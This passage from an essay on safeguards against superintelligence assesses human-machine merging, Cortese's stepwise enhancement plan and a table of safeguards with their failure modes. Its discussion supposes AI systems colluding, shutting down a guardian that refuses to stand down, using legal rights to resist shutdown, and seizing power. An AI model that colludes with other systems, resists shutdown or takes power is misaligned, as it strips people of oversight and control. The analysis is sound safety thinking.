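There is evidence that trade makes peace more likely. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But in both cases the two sides were people with similar abilities, who had reason for restraint because they could hurt one another and expected to keep needing one another. A superintelligence might not need humans or be at risk from them.

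### Merging with machines

Kurzweil would close the gap in ability between people and AI by enhancing people. He expects that in the 2030s, tiny robots will enter the brain through its blood vessels and connect the neocortex, the outer layer involved in abstract thought, to remote computers. A person could then draw on extra processing power much as a phone does, and he expects this to lead to the Singularity by 2045. On this view, people would be part of a superintelligence rather than face it as outsiders.

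The brain implants of the mid-2020s are a long way from this. Neuralink, an American company, gave its first patient an implant with 1,024 electrodes in January 2024. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so one electrode for every thousand neurons would require about 84,000 times as many electrodes. Even if the number doubled every year, it would not get that high until about 2040.

Communication is somewhat further along. In 2023, researchers at Stanford University reported that an implant let a woman who had lost clear speech produce 62 words a minute by trying to talk, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation. About a quarter of the words were wrong when she could choose from a large vocabulary. Restoring part of a lost ability, as the implant did, is much easier than giving a healthy person a new one.

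The main obstacle is that the biological part of the mind is slow, and a better connection would not change that. If a machine 1,000 times as fast as the brain took over some of a merged person's thinking, the part left to the brain would account for nearly all the time needed to make a decision.

| Thinking left to the brain | Overall gain in speed |
|---|---|
| 50 minutes | 2 times |
| 10 minutes | 10 times |
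| 1 minute | 91 times |
| 6 seconds | 500 times |

To get even halfway to the machine's speed, the person must hand over all but six seconds of the decision, and it is then unclear in what sense the person is still making it. Kurzweil would answer that the machine part belongs to the person as much as the brain does. That may be a reasonable view of identity, but the person's interests are protected only if developers align the machine part with them, just as they would have to align a separate AI. A fault in the machine part, or an intruder with access to it, could also influence the person's thoughts directly.

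Cortese thinks the danger comes from the difference in ability between AI and people, so keeping the two about equal should remove it. Under this proposal, an AI would improve itself in steps, and before each step it would have to raise human intelligence to the level it was about to reach. It would design a test to compare itself with people, then find a medical or technical way to enhance their brains until they were about equal to it. Everyone might end up superintelligent by present standards, though not compared with one another.

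He acknowledges that people are harder to improve than software, because a surgeon or a drug has to change living tissue, whereas an AI can rewrite a file. Changing a brain too quickly might also break the continuity between the person before and after, much as replacing a large part of it with someone else's would. If an AI could complete each step in four months and the matching change in people took five years, ten steps would take fifty years instead of a little over three. Developers who ignored the rule would be far ahead long before then.

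Cortese's solution is gradual uploading, in which engineers replace parts of the brain one at a time with computer simulations. People whose minds were entirely software could improve as easily as an AI. Nobody knows whether this is feasible, or whether the result would be the same person or a copy that believed it was. The plan also requires the technology to exist before AI has surpassed humans.

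Another weakness, which uploading would not fix, is that the AI must keep treating human enhancement as a necessary step each time it rewrites itself. Cortese presents the plan as a way around the problem of building an AI whose goals survive repeated self-improvement, yet the plan depends on this goal surviving. The AI would also write the test of equality and design the changes to people's brains. If people could not check its work, they would have to trust it at least as much as babies trust their mothers in Hinton's analogy.

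Equality might not make people safe even if Cortese's plan succeeded. Among billions of superintelligent people and machines, some would want to do harm. If one of them could make a weapon that the others could not stop, equal intelligence would be no defence. Sotala and Yampolskiy listed merging as a promising response for the medium term, but not among the most promising for the long term.

### Comparing and combining the safeguards

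| Safeguard | What it needs before oversight fails | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Goals set in advance | A way to instil the right goals and verify them | A hidden error appears once nobody can correct it |
| Single guardian | Worldwide surveillance, agreed powers and a trustworthy guardian | The guardian misses a rival, or nobody can stop its abuses |
| Law and trade | AI rights in law, working courts and a lasting human role in the economy | AI systems no longer need people or fear a conflict with them |
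| Merging | Safe enhancement that is available to most people and keeps pace with AI | The brain falls behind, or the machine part serves other ends |
| Peer regulation | Several independent systems of similar strength, with rewards for protecting people | The systems collude, share blind spots or stop valuing human interests |

Peer regulation and AI rights would partly complement each other. Peers need something to take away from an offender, and a system that owns property could lose some of it rather than its existence. Courts could fine it for a small offence and save the most severe penalties for an attempt to seize power. Its rivals could examine the accounts that people could not follow. The two schemes conflict over rewards, however, because Brin would offer systems extra processing power and reproduction by splitting, which Salib and Goldstein would restrict to preserve the balance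 of power with people.

AI rights also fit poorly with corrigibility, which is an AI's willingness to accept shutdown, because a law that lets an AI sue anyone who destroys it makes shutting it down more difficult. A government could apply different rules to different systems, keeping corrigible ones as tools and granting rights only to those that people could no longer safely switch off. But if rights let those systems earn more, developers might have a reason to make their systems harder to control.

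A guardian could help with merging by holding back superintelligence while doctors learned to enhance people safely. Enhanced people would have more to sell to AI systems and would be harder to defeat, which would strengthen the incentives for peace. Salib and Goldstein recommend raising human ability for this reason. But a guardian strong enough to overrule every other AI would not be their equal, so people would probably have to choose between a guardian and peer regulation, at least at any one time.

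Combining safeguards adds less protection than it seems to if the same mistake can defeat them all. The guardian has to want to stand down, the machine part of a merged mind has to serve its owner, and at least some of the rival systems have to report harm to people. A hidden flaw in how developers instil goals could undermine all three. Trade might still work despite such a flaw, because it does not require AI systems to care about people. It would stop working if those systems became powerful enough to take what they wanted without losing anything.
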